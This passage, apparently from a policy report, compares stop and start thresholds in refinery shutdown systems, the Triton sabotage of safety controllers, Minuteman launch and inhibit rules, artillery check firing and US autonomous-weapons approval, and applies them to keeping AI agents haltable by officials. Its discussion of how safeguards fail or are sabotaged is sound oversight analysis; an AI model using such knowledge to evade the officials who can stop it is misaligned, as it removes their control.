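The shared fault makes a two-of-three system about four times as likely to miss a danger and a one-of-two system about eleven times as likely, so one-of-two loses nearly all its safety advantage over two-of-three. As with the seven officials who shared a dashboard, a plant would gain more from a sensor of a different make, calibrated by a different technician, than from a fourth identical one.

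*Comparison of 2oo3 voting and 2oo2 voting* (2018), by the engineering consultancy Kenexis, shows a milder form of the same problem. In its figures, a single device fails to act on demand with probability 0.033. A pair in which either device can trigger a shutdown fails with probability 0.0014, but trips falsely twice as often as a single device. If the two devices failed independently, the pair's failure probability would be 0.033 squared, or only 0.0011. The actual figure is probably higher because hidden faults accumulate between inspections, so both devices are least reliable just before the next inspection.

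Plants that save equipment by using the same sensors for ordinary control and for shutdown can also let a single fault both create a danger and prevent the shutdown. Many plants moved to two-of-three voting to reduce false trips, and many also began to run their ordinary controls on the middle reading of three sensors. *What Is the Real Risk Reduction for 3 Sensors* (2021), a conference presentation, reports that some facilities combined the two ideas without really analysing the result. Suppose a tank's controls and shutdown system share three level sensors, and two of them stick at half full. The controls may keep filling the tank, and when the third sensor shows that it is about to overflow, the two stuck sensors outvote it and the shutdown system doesn't act.

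The California Department of Industrial Relations' refinery rule, *Process Safety Management for Petroleum Refineries*, requires that where a plant relies on independent layers of protection, each layer be independent of the others and of whatever could start the accident.

### What a false trip costs

*Safety Instrumented Functions and Systems*, a textbook chapter, observes that a plant with enough sensors and shutdown systems to rule out every danger would suffer constant false trips. Public figures for the cost of a false trip are scarce, but one comes from Petro Rabigh, a Saudi refining and chemical complex that a false trip halted for more than a week in August 2017, according to E&E News. Its owner sold more than $9 billion of products a year, or about $170 million a week. The actual loss was probably much smaller than a week's sales, because only part of the complex had tripped. An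 ordinary false trip would also be shorter, because much of that week was spent searching for hackers. Missed dangers cost more, and in 2016 Hydrocarbon Engineering's *California announces major regulatory proposal for refineries* put the average cost of major refinery incidents to Californians at $800 million a year in disrupted fuel supplies alone.

False trips can endanger people as well as lose money, because every one leads to a restart. During a restart, many things happen at once, and operators run by hand many systems that are normally automatic. In a bulletin issued after a hurricane, the U.S. Chemical Safety Board reported that three of the 38 significant accidents it had investigated since 1998 happened while continuous processes were starting up. Those three accidents killed 22 people and injured more than 170.

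The CSB's digest of startup accidents repeats an industry estimate that incidents happen five times more often during startup than in normal operation. The estimate rests on property losses recorded up to 1992, and it is unclear whether it compares incidents per hour or total incidents. If a plant spends 5 per cent of its time starting up, the hourly reading implies that startups account for about a fifth of incidents, but the industry body behind the estimate found that they account for most. The other reading implies that an hour of startup is about 95 times as dangerous as an ordinary hour. A 2010 study of refineries attributed half of all incidents to startups, shutdowns and other infrequent events, which also suggests an hourly risk well above five times the normal one.

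The danger of restarting changes the choice between voting rules. Suppose the sensors vote a million times and face a real danger in a thousand of those votes. With the probabilities in the table and no shared fault, one-of-two would miss about 0.2 fewer dangers than two-of-three but cause about 38,000 more restarts. If more than one restart in 190,000 led to an equally bad accident, one-of-two would be the more dangerous rule. Real sensors give false alarms much less often than these invented ones, so the example exaggerates the gap. Still, a designer can't assume that stopping is the cautious choice whenever there is doubt, as they could for a factory machine that a supervisor can check and restart within a few minutes.

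Restarts also need stricter rules than stops. Two people died at Bayer CropScience's pesticide plant in West Virginia in 2008, when a vessel exploded as the company restarted a unit after a long outage. The company had installed a new control system but skipped its standard safety review, did not test and calibrate the equipment, and gave operators too little training on the new system. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board recommends a thorough review before any startup that follows an emergency shutdown, and approval from more senior managers before workers open equipment that they can't verify is free of pressure. Under these rules, several people must check the plant before it restarts, even though it can trip without anyone's consent.

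### Who may order a shutdown

People can also stop a plant before its instruments do. US federal workplace rules assign emergency shutdown to "qualified operators", whom the employer has trained for the task. Other employees have only a right to refuse work that they reasonably believe would kill or seriously injure them. A maintenance worker who smells gas therefore has a right to leave but not to shut down the unit.

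California gave other workers a larger role in shutdowns after a 2012 fire at Chevron's refinery in Richmond. Under its refinery rule, any employee, including a contractor's, may recommend that the operator in charge partly or completely shut down a unit because of a process safety hazard. The operator may order the shutdown without anyone's approval. The employer must document the recommendations and the shutdowns. One person, the operator, is therefore enough to stop a unit. Similarly, on a train between stations, a passenger can raise the alarm but the driver decides where to halt.

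The arrangement makes sense where a badly executed stop is dangerous. A worker who smells gas may not know which valve to close first, and the operator may not know that there is a leak. The arrangement also filters out mistakes. If each of fifty workers could stop the unit, and each had a one in a thousand chance per day of doing so wrongly, the unit would halt needlessly about every twenty days. An operator who rejected nine in ten mistaken requests would reduce this to about once in 200 days. But if the same operator also rejected one sound request in ten, the unit would keep running in one in ten of the cases where only a worker had noticed a danger.

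Fear of blame could make that second error more common, because a shutdown is visible and expensive, whereas a wrongly rejected warning often has no consequences. California's rule does little about this. An employer has thirty days to answer a written hazard report, but the stop-work provision sets no deadline for answering a recommended shutdown and doesn't require the operator to give reasons for refusing. One remedy would be to require the operator to record a reason, which would take a minute or two. Another would be to let the worker order a short list of safe partial stops, such as cutting off the fuel to a furnace, and leave the full shutdown to the operator.

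Before the Richmond fire, Chevron's own safety experts had written five reports recommending measures against the corrosion that destroyed the pipe, but managers had not carried them out, according to Cal/OSHA, the state's workplace safety regulator. The pipe failed where the experts had predicted. A power to recommend an immediate shutdown wouldn't have helped much, since managers had already ignored the experts' recommendations. For dangers that develop slowly, California relies on a different provision, which puts the burden on whoever declines to act. An employer may reject a safety team's recommendation only by showing in writing that it contains factual errors, is irrelevant to process safety or is infeasible. Cost alone doesn't count as infeasibility.

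The EPA's 2024 rule gave employees at many chemical facilities stop-work authority, but in February 2026 the agency proposed revising the rule. Haynes Boone's *EPA Proposes Rollback of Chemical Accident Prevention Rules* describes the proposal as eliminating the stop-work provisions, while Sidley, also a law firm, describes it as limiting the paperwork they require. EPA's *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026) justifies the revisions as a way to avoid duplication and match the older workplace rules, which would leave a worker who smells gas with the right to refuse work. California is considering a bill that would move in the other direction, SB 966, which would require employers to adopt the split between recommending and ordering by April 2027, according to a California Legislature analysis.

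Government officials also differ in their power to shut down a plant. In the United States, a federal workplace inspector who finds an imminent danger can't close the plant; the Secretary of Labor has to ask a court to do it. The EPA can issue its own order when going to court is impracticable, but the order lasts at most sixty days. In the European Union, authorities must prohibit the operation of a plant whose safety measures are seriously deficient.

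### Triton

The automatic shutdown of the Petro Rabigh refinery in August 2017 exposed an attack on the shutdown system itself. Hackers had installed malicious software, later named Triton, on the plant's safety controllers. The US Department of Justice's *Four Russian Government Employees Charged in Two Historical Hacking Campaigns* describes an indictment alleging that a programmer at a Russian defence research institute and others designed the software to stop the safety system from working while everything appeared normal. This would have let them damage the refinery and injure people nearby. Instead, the software caused a fault, and the safety system shut the refinery down twice.

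The first shutdown, in June, didn't reveal the attack. Specialists from Schneider Electric, which made the controllers, tested the unit that had tripped and found nothing very unusual, and the plant restarted. On 4 August two shutdown systems tripped while operators in the control room saw nothing wrong. Engineers searched more widely and found suspicious network traffic, but at first they couldn't rule out an insider. Fox Business' *Hack at Saudi Petrochemical Plant Compromised a Safety Shut-Off System* called the shutdown a lucky break, because a bug in the attackers' code had caused it.

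Voting between processors helped reveal the sabotage. Each controller contains three processors that run the same program and compare results, according to *TRISIS Malware* (2017), a report by the security company Dragos. If one processor's result differs from the other two, the controller treats that processor as faulty and removes it from service. FireEye, which investigated, found that the plant shut down after a check on the code in the redundant processors failed, according to Automation World's *Cyber Attack Hits Safety System in Critical Infrastructure*. Engineers had included the redundancy to deal with random faults, and it couldn't have been relied on to expose sabotage. MITRE's *Implement Redundant Processing and Memory* warns that a determined attacker may corrupt several processors at once, and three processors corrupted in the same way would produce matching results.

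The attackers apparently wanted a missed stop but caused a wrongful one. Dragos considers a wrongful stop much easier to cause. To halt a plant, an attacker only has to make the safety system look unreliable, because engineers will probably keep the plant down while they investigate. To cause an explosion, the attacker needs detailed knowledge of the process and a point where no mechanical protection, such as a relief valve, would prevent the damage. A fail-safe default therefore makes sabotage easier but usually less harmful. It gives anyone who can access the controllers something like the veto that a one-person stop gives each of the seven officials.

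The June trip shows the risk of restarting a plant before anyone knows why it shut down. When most unexplained trips come from faulty equipment, engineers will tend to treat the next one as another fault. A rule that kept the plant shut until someone found the cause might have exposed the attackers two months earlier. But it would also make every false trip far more expensive and let a saboteur who caused a trip keep the plant shut for longer. A compromise would let the plant restart after one unexplained trip, with extra monitoring and a fresh copy of the safety program, and require a full investigation after a second.

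The controllers already had a simpler protection, a physical key switch that would have blocked changes to their program in its normal position, but someone had left it in the position that allowed changes. Engineers rarely need to reprogram a safety system, so a plant could require two people to approve each use of the key without delaying emergency stops.

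## Launch votes and inhibit commands in the Minuteman missile force

The designers of a refinery's shutdown system can usually accept a false trip as the lesser harm, but nuclear planners had a harder choice. An unauthorised launch could start a nuclear war. But if one disloyal officer could block an authorised launch, an enemy might doubt that the missiles would launch at all, and they would no longer deter an attack. The engineers of the Minuteman, the US Air Force's land-based nuclear missile since the early 1960s, compromised. One crew could stop a launch attempted by only one other crew, but once two crews had ordered a launch, nobody could stop it.

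### Two crews to launch

A Minuteman squadron has fifty missiles in underground silos and five launch control centres, with two officers on duty in each. Buried cables link the centres and the silos, so any crew can send commands to all fifty missiles.

Only the President can authorise a launch, according to the National Park Service's *Countdown to Doomsday*, which describes the procedure at a preserved launch centre. When an order arrives, the two officers check that it is genuine, take two keys from a safe and turn them together. The switches are twelve feet apart, so one person can't turn both at once. *The myth of the big red button*, an Air Force account by Wiese, explains that in the present Minuteman III, the officers must turn a key and three other switches at the same moment. This sends one *launch vote* to the missiles. A second vote has to come from another centre or an airborne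 command post. In the original design, equipment in each silo identified which centre had sent a vote and ignored any further votes from it, so one crew couldn't vote twice.

The start threshold is therefore two crews, or four officers if both votes come from the ground. But the crews vote only on whether a valid order has arrived. The President alone decides whether to go to war, so the start threshold for that decision is one person. The second vote protects against mutiny and error in the launch centres, but not against a wrongful order from the President.

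In the US Air Force's *Report on Minuteman Flexibility and Safety Study Group* (1961), a government committee that reviewed the Minuteman before its deployment doubted that the usual rule of two people was enough for a system that could fire fifty missiles at once. Calculations of the risk assumed that people fail independently. The committee considered this inappropriate for people working in similar environments, and noted that aircraft hijackings and attacks on police officers come in spurts. It also recommended a simple wall between the two officers in each centre, to make it harder for one to coerce the other during a launch.

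### One crew to inhibit

A crew that sees an unauthorised launch vote can send an *inhibit command*, which cancels it. In *The Terrorist Threat to World Nuclear Programs*, Blair and Brewer (1977) wrote that in the recent past, a vote by one crew automatically alerted every other centre in the squadron by cable, and each crew had a duty to cancel an unauthorised vote. Bruce Blair had been a Minuteman launch officer in the early 1970s, according to the National Park Service.

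The US Air Force's *Safety Rules for the Intercontinental Ballistic Missile Weapon Systems* (1996) made the same duty explicit by requiring a crew to begin inhibiting immediately unless it had received and authenticated an order. The rule leaves little room for the unilateralist's curse, since the officers only have to know whether they hold a valid order and don't have to judge whether a launch is wise.

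The 1961 committee's report explains why the inhibit command had limits. The command was there because a crew might vote to launch through error, confusion or disloyalty, but a hostile agent in a launch centre could also use it to obstruct a real order. The designers therefore let a second crew's vote start the countdown regardless of any inhibit command. The report and Blair and Brewer's account together give the following rules for the 1970s.

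| Launch votes received | No inhibit command | At least one inhibit command |
|---|---|---|
| None | No launch | No launch |
| From one crew | Launch after a delay of hours | No launch unless another crew votes |
| From two crews | Launch within seconds | Launch within seconds |

The stop threshold was one crew when a launch had a single vote, but once it had two votes, no number of inhibit commands could stop it. The override threshold was two crews, including the one whose vote had been blocked. Blair and Brewer note that three loyal crews couldn't cancel an unauthorised launch by the other two. In the ransomware example, by contrast, three objectors out of seven could always prevent the start. According to Wiese, the Minuteman III still has an override that lets several centres overrule one that tries to inhibit an authorised launch.

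Letting two crews prevail over three makes sense only if some crews may be dead. Suppose each of the five centres independently has an even chance of surviving an attack. The probability that at least two survive is 0.81, but the probability that at least three survive is only 0.50. A majority rule, which requires three crews, would protect better against mutiny but would leave the squadron unable to launch after half of such attacks.

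The 1961 committee also wanted to fix a fault in the inhibit command, which cancelled a launch vote without erasing it. The silo still held the first vote and needed only one more, from a different centre, to launch. Returning the missiles to normal required a visit to every silo. The committee warned that until then, the other crews would be tense and expecting a real order, and a single deranged crew could complete the launch. It recommended that the silos clear the old vote automatically after a short delay, without letting one officer block launches permanently.

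The committee also considered a design without inhibit commands, in which a launch vote would expire after about five minutes unless a second crew confirmed it. An agent could not obstruct an order by sending inhibit commands, but a lone surviving crew could never launch. That crew would therefore first send a coded request to all the other centres, and if none replied, its single vote would count.

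### When no other crew responded

In the Minuteman system as first designed, if one crew voted to launch and nobody inhibited the vote, a timer launched the missiles after six hours, according to the 1961 report. Blair and Brewer confirm that the delay still lasted hours in the 1970s. They write that it gave the other crews time to cancel an unauthorised vote, and let one crew carry out its orders if an attack had destroyed the other four centres.

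If no crew voted, the missiles therefore stayed in their silos, which is a fail-safe default. Once one crew had voted, silence from the others led to a launch, which is a fail-deadly element. The timer could not cause a launch by itself, because two officers had to turn their keys first.

With the survival figures used above, the timer raises a squadron's chance of being able to retaliate from 0.81 to 0.97. How much it reduces safety depends on whether the other crews can be relied on to inhibit an unauthorised launch. If each crew has a one in a thousand chance of being ready to launch without an order, two of the five would be ready to do so in about one in 100,000 cases. A single crew would be ready in about one in 200 cases, but its launch would succeed only if all four others missed the alert. If each misses it independently with probability 0.1, the chance of an unauthorised launch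 by this route is about one in two million.

A shared fault reverses the comparison. If there is a one in a hundred chance that a cable failure blocks every inhibit command after the vote has arrived, the risk from a single crew rises to about one in 20,000, five times the risk from two crews acting together. These figures are invented and pessimistic about the officers, but which risk is larger depends as much on the network as on the officers.

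The 1961 committee also recommended a switch that would keep each missile disarmed until its crew enabled it. In the proposed design, a continuous tone on a buried cable held the switch in its safe position, and the missile became armed if the tone stopped. The engineers called this "fail-enabled". They rejected a fail-safe switch because one explosion at a launch centre could cut the cables to ten silos and disable all ten missiles. An armed missile would still need launch votes. But a cable can also break in peacetime, and the report acknowledged that a silo whose direct line had failed would arm without any positive indication at the launch centre.

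### What changed

The most important change came in 1977. Until then, Blair and Brewer wrote, nothing physically prevented two cooperating crews from launching without presidential authority. Crews used the launch codes in their safes only to check an order, and the missiles could be launched without them. Blair (2015) says the panel used to unlock the missiles was set to eight zeros, which every crew knew. The Air Force told Congress that no such code had ever been used, but Blair cites a 1973 technical manual with instructions for crews to keep the switches at 00000000.

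In 1977 the Strategic Air Command, which ran the missile force, installed new panels that needed an unlock code, which higher command would send with the launch order. An official history that Blair quotes says the purpose was to remove each centre's "independent launch capability". Part of the reason was to save money. The command wanted to employ fewer crews, which meant more frequent shifts, so it decided to let one officer in each centre sleep on duty and needed a technical safeguard to compensate for having only one awake.

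After the change, a launch required a code from higher command. Two disloyal crews could no longer launch without obtaining the code, and neither could one disloyal crew that waited for the timer. But the change also created a weakness, which Blair and Brewer had foreseen when they recommended such a lock. If only the national leadership can release the code, an attack that kills the leadership may prevent every missile from being launched, however many crews survive.

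The 1996 safety rules kept the timer, with a minimum setting of six hours for one version of the Minuteman and thirty minutes for another. The rules also required at least two centres to be able to monitor and inhibit every missile. If one centre could launch a missile and no other could inhibit it, somebody had to lock the missile's safety switch by hand.

When only one centre still had control in peacetime, its crew had to remove the launch codes from its equipment and keep only the inhibit code, so it could stop a launch but not start one. At certain advanced stages of readiness for war, the crew could keep the launch codes, and a second crew was to join it as soon as possible, so that four officers in one place replaced two crews in separate places. Silence from the other four centres probably meant broken equipment in peacetime, but in a crisis it might mean that their crews were dead,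 and the rules then allowed the survivors to act.

A fault in October 2010 showed that a whole squadron could lose contact without an attack. *No Significant Threat From Missile Glitch, Officials Say* (Cronk, 2010) reports that fifty Minuteman III missiles in Wyoming were out of contact with their launch centres for nearly 45 minutes. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the likely cause was a failed mechanical part that put the signals between centres and silos out of step until they jammed the network. A fault that long would outlast a timer set to the thirty-minute minimum, so a launch vote that reached the silos just before the fault might take effect before anyone could cancel it. A disloyal crew would also have needed the unlock code.

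More recent Air Force accounts say a launch takes two votes. 20th Air Force's *Mighty Ninety demonstrates weapon system reliability* (2016) says two different votes enable a launch, and an officer Wiese quotes says one crew can't launch alone. Neither account mentions the timer, so the delayed single vote is best treated as historical.

Air & Space Forces Magazine reported in 2020 that the crews must send the missiles what amounts to an order to stand down every six hours. If the crews don't respond to the prompt for this order within ten minutes, the missiles begin to accept commands from an airborne command post. A retired Air Force pilot quoted in The War Zone's *No, The United States Doesn’t Have An Automatic “Dead Hand” Trigger* said that any other launch centre can also answer the prompt. Silence from the crews therefore widens the group of people who can order a launch, but the missiles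 still can't launch until a person sends the launch codes.

### The argument for retaliating after silence

The unlock code created a weakness, because an enemy could use a few missiles to kill a country's leaders before they gave any order. The country's own missiles would then stay in their silos, and the enemy would have disarmed it by killing perhaps a few dozen people. A fail-deadly default is meant to remove that advantage by making silence from the leadership lead to retaliation. The enemy has to know about the threat in advance, because retaliation after the attack can no longer prevent it.

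The best-known example is Perimeter, a Soviet system that Russia apparently still has. Early reports described it as almost automatic. Officials would switch it on in a crisis. If sensors then detected a nuclear attack on Moscow and communications with the top commanders failed, it would transmit launch orders by rocket. The journalist David Hoffman later gave a different account, summarised by The War Zone, in which a Soviet leader who was unsure whether an attack was coming could pass the decision to three duty officers in a deep bunker. If the leadership was then wiped out, those three would decide whether to launch the rockets that carried the order.

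Each British prime minister writes secret letters of instruction to the commanders of the country's nuclear-armed submarines, who open them if an attack has destroyed the government. The letters may order retaliation or forbid it. An enemy can't know which, so killing the government doesn't guarantee safety from its submarines. The letters take effect when the government goes silent, but people still have to act on them. In Hoffman's account of Perimeter, silence also transfers the decision to somebody else and does not make the launch automatic.

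The main objection is that lost communication is weak evidence of an attack. Suppose equipment failures silence a command system once every ten years, and an attack on the leadership would do so once every ten thousand years. When the system goes silent, a fault is a thousand times more likely than an attack. Now suppose the system also has blast sensors that always detect a real attack and give a false alarm in one equipment outage in a thousand. If the system goes silent and the sensors go off, an attack is about as likely as a fault, so launching would still carry about an even chance of starting a nuclear war by mistake. An earthquake could make the odds worse by cutting the cables and triggering the sensors at the same time.

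William Odom, of the White House national security staff, raised a related objection in 1979 to launching missiles on electronic warning of an attack. He argued that the warning systems weren't good enough (National Security Archive, 2019). A technical fault can cause a nuclear war both under launch on warning, which acts on a signal, and under a fail-deadly default, which acts on the absence of one.

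Defenders of deterrence can reply that the figures above leave out the main benefit, which is that a credible threat makes an attack less likely. They can add that a system like Perimeter is switched on only in a crisis, when an attack is more probable than usual. Even a small chance of retaliation may discourage a first strike. According to the National Security Archive, a directive by President Ronald Reagan included launch on warning as a way to keep Moscow "uncertain".

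The reply is reasonable, but the system would have to be very effective at deterring attacks to justify its risk. In the example, a system that was always on would launch by mistake about once in ten thousand years, as often as the attack it was meant to deter. If both disasters were equally bad, it would have to prevent every such attack just to offset the harm from its mistaken launches. Switching it on only in a crisis reduces the number of ordinary faults that could trigger it, but people are also more likely to believe a false alarm in a crisis. Leaving the final decision to duty officers adds a check if they have some information besides the silence and the sensors.

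A command system that can survive an attack is a less dangerous way to deny an enemy any benefit from killing the leadership. Blair (2020), in *Loose Cannons*, called for a robust and enduring system of this kind, so that retaliation remains possible. If some legitimate commander and some missiles are likely to survive, silence from the leadership need not trigger a launch. Submarines already make up the core of America's ability to retaliate, according to The War Zone. Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, two retired US officers, nevertheless proposed an American "dead hand" in 2019, and other experts promptly criticised the idea. An automatic system adds little if the surviving forces and commanders are enough to retaliate, so the case for one depends on showing that they would be too few.

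### Applying the rules to AI operations

A launched missile can't be recalled, so the power to inhibit matters only before release. The same is true of the agents that could wipe every server within a second. Many AI operations are more like artillery, because they proceed in steps and can be stopped between them. Missiles can also be launched one after another, and the 1961 committee wanted to be able to interrupt such a launch in case the first missile had gone by mistake or the war plan was wrong. Likewise, if agents disable a gang's servers in batches, officials have a chance to notice after the first batch that one server belongs to a hospital, and stop.

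Two of the Minuteman's safety rules apply to AI agents with little change. Halting an operation should cancel its earlier approvals, because otherwise one more official could restart it when the designer meant to require five. And if officials lose the ability to stop the agents, the agents should lose permission to begin anything new, just as a missile had to be locked if no other centre could inhibit it.

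The single-vote timer is harder to copy. It relied on crews who were on duty day and night, received an automatic alert and were explicitly required to object. Their silence was much stronger evidence of consent than an official's failure to answer an email over a weekend. If one official's approval took effect after two days without objection, that official could often act alone.

The argument for fail-deadly retaliation transfers least well to AI agents. It assumes that a country which fails to retaliate may never get another chance. A ransomware gang might cut the officials' connection to the agents, knowing that a fail-safe default would halt the attack on its servers, but the government could restore the connection and resume a few days later. Agents that kept going without contact would also be hardest to correct when they were themselves at fault, especially if they had caused the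 loss of contact.

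## Ordering and stopping fire: artillery, air support and autonomous weapons

An artillery battery may fire at one target for many minutes, so its soldiers can stop partway, whereas a missile crew can't stop an attack after launch. Armies make use of this by requiring several people to agree before the first shell is fired, then letting anyone who sees a danger interrupt the firing.

### Check firing

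An observer who spots an enemy position radios a request for fire. A fire direction centre calculates how to aim the guns, and a headquarters checks that no friendly troops or aircraft are in the way. An officer then orders the mission, and a cannon battery fires. The U.S. Army's *FM 6-50* calls the battery the basic firing element of an artillery battalion. Each of these people checks something different, and a refusal from any of them normally prevents the mission. In the ransomware example, by contrast, the seven officials all voted on the same question.

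Stopping fire is much simpler than ordering it. *Check Firing and Cancel Check Firing*, a page from the manual for a naval gunfire simulator, states that anyone who sees an unsafe situation can command "check firing", and the ship then stops firing instantly. Artillery on land uses the same command, so even the most junior soldier on a gun can stop a battery that a senior officer has ordered to fire.

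In the simulator manual, the person who called check firing must announce "cancel check firing" before the mission can continue, so restarting takes one particular person. This makes sense because the caller saw the danger and knows best whether it has passed. However, a caller who is stubborn, wounded or out of radio contact could keep the guns silent. A commander can order a stubborn caller to cancel, but a rule for real operations also needs someone who can act for a caller who doesn't answer. On US training ranges, firing that stops because of an accident normally resumes only when the range's control office agrees, so a person who didn't see the danger can approve the restart after an investigation.

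Some invented but plausible figures illustrate why armies accept mistaken calls to stop firing. Suppose six guns each fire two shells a minute, and each shell takes thirty seconds to land. A mistaken call that stops the guns for two minutes delays 24 shells, which the battery can fire afterwards. If the shells are falling on friendly troops, the guns fire twelve more for every minute without a call, and six are still in the air when they stop. If the caller had to spend twenty seconds finding a second person to agree, the guns would fire another four.

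Abuse of the power to stop fire is also easier to control than abuse of an escalator's stop button, which someone can press without being identified. The caller is usually a known member of a small unit or has a call sign on a military radio network, and a soldier who halts fire out of malice can face a court martial. If the caller finds that nothing is wrong, the stop is brief, and the guns are still loaded and aimed.

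Stopping fire is more dangerous when soldiers depend on the guns to survive. Infantry about to be overrun may call for a prearranged barrage directly in front of their position, and a two-minute pause in firing could then get them killed. Artillery doctrine still allows a call to stop firing, because badly aimed shells could also kill them.

### Abort calls in close air support

Aircraft that attack close to friendly troops work under similar rules. The U.S. Marine Corps' *Supporting Arms Observer, Spotter, and Controller* (1998) is a field reference for requesting and controlling air support, mortars, artillery and naval gunfire. A trained controller on the ground or in another aircraft usually has to tell an attacking aircraft's pilot "cleared hot" before each attack. Under a looser form of control, one clearance covers several attacks. In both cases, the controller can call "abort" until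 the pilot releases a weapon, and the pilot can decline to release one.

When troops urgently need air support, the controller sends the request straight to the centre that assigns aircraft, while the headquarters in between listen. If those headquarters say nothing, they are taken to have consented. Like the single-vote timer in the Minuteman force, this arrangement requires that the people whose silence counts as consent are listening. It is less risky here because the pilot still needs the controller's clearance before attacking.

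US procedures allow an abort code because an enemy who found the right frequency could otherwise protect a target by calling "abort". When the aircraft arrives, its pilot gives the controller a challenge. The controller looks up the correct reply in a shared table but doesn't transmit it, and that reply becomes the code for stopping the attack. The pilot can then tell a real abort from a fake one without a conversation, and one person can still stop the attack. If nobody has arranged a code, the controller calls the abort in plain speech. This puts speed ahead of security, which is reasonable because ignoring a real abort may kill people, while obeying a fake one usually wastes only one pass.

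After an abort, the pilot normally flies round again and needs a new clearance for the next attack, so resuming a halted attack must meet the same threshold as starting one.

Letting one person stop an attack can't make up for skipping the checks before it starts. On 28 March 2003 two American A-10 pilots in southern Iraq mistook a British patrol for Iraqi vehicles and attacked without a controller's clearance. They fired on the patrol twice, killing Lance Corporal of Horse Matty Hull, before a controller ordered them to abort. One person could give that order, but first had to learn where the British were and what the pilots were shooting at. Asking for clearance would have brought both facts together before the first shot.

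### Who approves an autonomous weapon

The main US rule on autonomous weapons concerns approval of the weapon before it reaches a battlefield. The Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected. The directive requires weapon designs to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't ban autonomous weapons or require a "human in the loop". That phrase never appears in the policy, as CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* pointed out about the 2012 version.

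Three officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development: the under secretaries of defense for policy and for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the second-highest US military officer. The weapon needs a second round of approvals before it enters operational use, with the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replacing the one for research and engineering. All three officials must agree at each stage, so any one of them can block the weapon. A substantial change to an approved weapon's algorithms, missions or targets restarts both reviews. Laboratory work and early experiments need neither review, according to Breaking Defense (2023).

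Four kinds of weapon don't need this senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons that have no autonomous mode
- defences that an operator supervises, when they protect crewed vehicles or bases with people on them from attacks that are too fast or too numerous to handle otherwise, and fire only at equipment
- supervised defences that protect deployed drones and uncrewed ships, also only against equipment
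- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-physical force against equipment, such as some kinds of jamming.

The exemption for defending uncrewed vehicles is newer than the others. The Department of Defense's 2012 directive exempted only the defence of "manned" installations and platforms. Cyber operations fall outside the directive, so the agents attacking the ransomware gang would need none of these approvals.

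The Deputy Secretary of Defense can also waive the reviews "in cases of urgent military need" if any one of the four officials involved requests it. Two people can then approve what would otherwise take three. The directive doesn't prevent an official from requesting a waiver because a colleague has refused, so the waiver is in effect an override. Human Rights Watch (2023) called it a significant loophole, and a simple calculation supports the concern. Suppose each official, including the deputy secretary, independently has a one in ten chance of supporting an unsafe weapon. All three reviewers would support it in one case in a thousand, but the chance that at least one of the four officials would request a waiver and the deputy secretary would grant it is about one in thirty. The directive also sets no expiry date for a waiver, although urgent needs usually end.

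Even without waivers, the six signatures are not fully independent, because two of the three officials are the same at both stages and one working group advises all the officials. If that group misreads a test, they may all approve a weapon because of the same mistake.

Outsiders can't easily tell how often the reviews stop anything. Human Rights Watch cites a Pentagon spokesperson's reported statement in 2019 that no weapon had yet been required to undergo one. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) quotes another spokesperson refusing to discuss the review of any particular weapon. A threshold of three gives little protection if hardly any weapon has to meet it.

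### Disengaging a weapon and losing contact with it

The directive covers stopping in less detail. It requires clear procedures for operators to activate and deactivate a weapon's functions. The department's principles for AI, which the directive incorporates, call for the ability to disengage or deactivate a deployed system that shows unintended behaviour. A weapon that can't complete an attack within the time and area its commander intended must end the attack or request an operator's input before continuing. No rule sets the number of people who must agree to stop, but one trained operator is evidently enough if the weapon has a control for stopping it.

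The directive does not require every autonomous weapon to let an operator intervene during an attack. It calls those that do "operator-supervised" and treats them as one type of autonomous weapon. A drone that searches for targets beyond radio range could be approved without this feature if the reviewers accepted the limits on where and for how long it could attack.

The 2012 version had an explicit rule that if an uncrewed platform carrying semi-autonomous weapons lost contact, it could not select and engage targets an authorised operator hadn't already selected. The 2023 text has no separate rule for lost communications, but much of the old protection survives in its definition of a semi-autonomous weapon, which is limited to targets an operator has selected whether or not the radio works. For autonomous weapons, the directive lists degraded communications and jamming among the causes of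 failure that designers must guard against, but it doesn't require the weapon to stop when contact is lost. It adds that minimising failures "does not mean achieving the lowest possible level of risk by never engaging targets."

So the directive's limits on time and area are a compromise between a fail-safe default and a fail-deadly one. An enemy with a jammer could easily defeat a weapon that stopped whenever it lost contact, but a weapon that continued could attack people whom its operators would have spared if they could still see them. A drone with permission to attack tanks in one valley for twenty minutes can still attack them if it is jammed, but it can do only limited harm after its operators lose contact.

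### The 2026 revision

The directive may soon change, because on 5 June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update within 90 days and a review every year after that. The update was still pending on 24 July, when *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) argued that the definitions needed updating. The deadline passed on 3 September, apparently without a published replacement, so the January 2023 version seems to remain in force.

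A week after the memorandum, Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to the Secretary of Defense to ask how the department would protect American and allied forces if a revision speeded up fielding, compressed testing or curtailed commanders' and operators' ability to exercise judgement (Gallego, 2026). Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to the annual defence bill to keep humans in authority over lethal force (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026, *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*). A House committee's version would extend the directive to mission planning (Air & Space Forces Magazine, *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*). That would matter for AI programs that draw up lists of targets for people to attack, because they don't fire weapons themselves.

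The memorandum also directs agencies to ensure that no company can, without the government's knowledge and approval, disable, degrade or prevent the use of an AI system that American forces depend on. A supplier that could switch off a weapon in wartime would have a veto over the operation, and so would anyone who hacked the supplier. But the company that built a model may be the first to discover a dangerous fault in it. Under the memorandum, the company can warn the government and ask for a shutdown, much as a Californian refinery worker can recommend one to the operator. The warning helps only if an official with the power to stop the system receives it in time.

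### Approving a weapon, an operation and an attack

In the senior reviews, officials decide whether the armed forces may have a type of weapon. A commander decides whether to use it in an operation, and a person may or may not decide on each individual attack.

| Decision | Who approves | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Having a type of autonomous weapon | Three senior officials before development, and three before fielding | The directive names nobody |
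| Using it in an operation | The responsible commander, under the rules of engagement | That commander or a superior |
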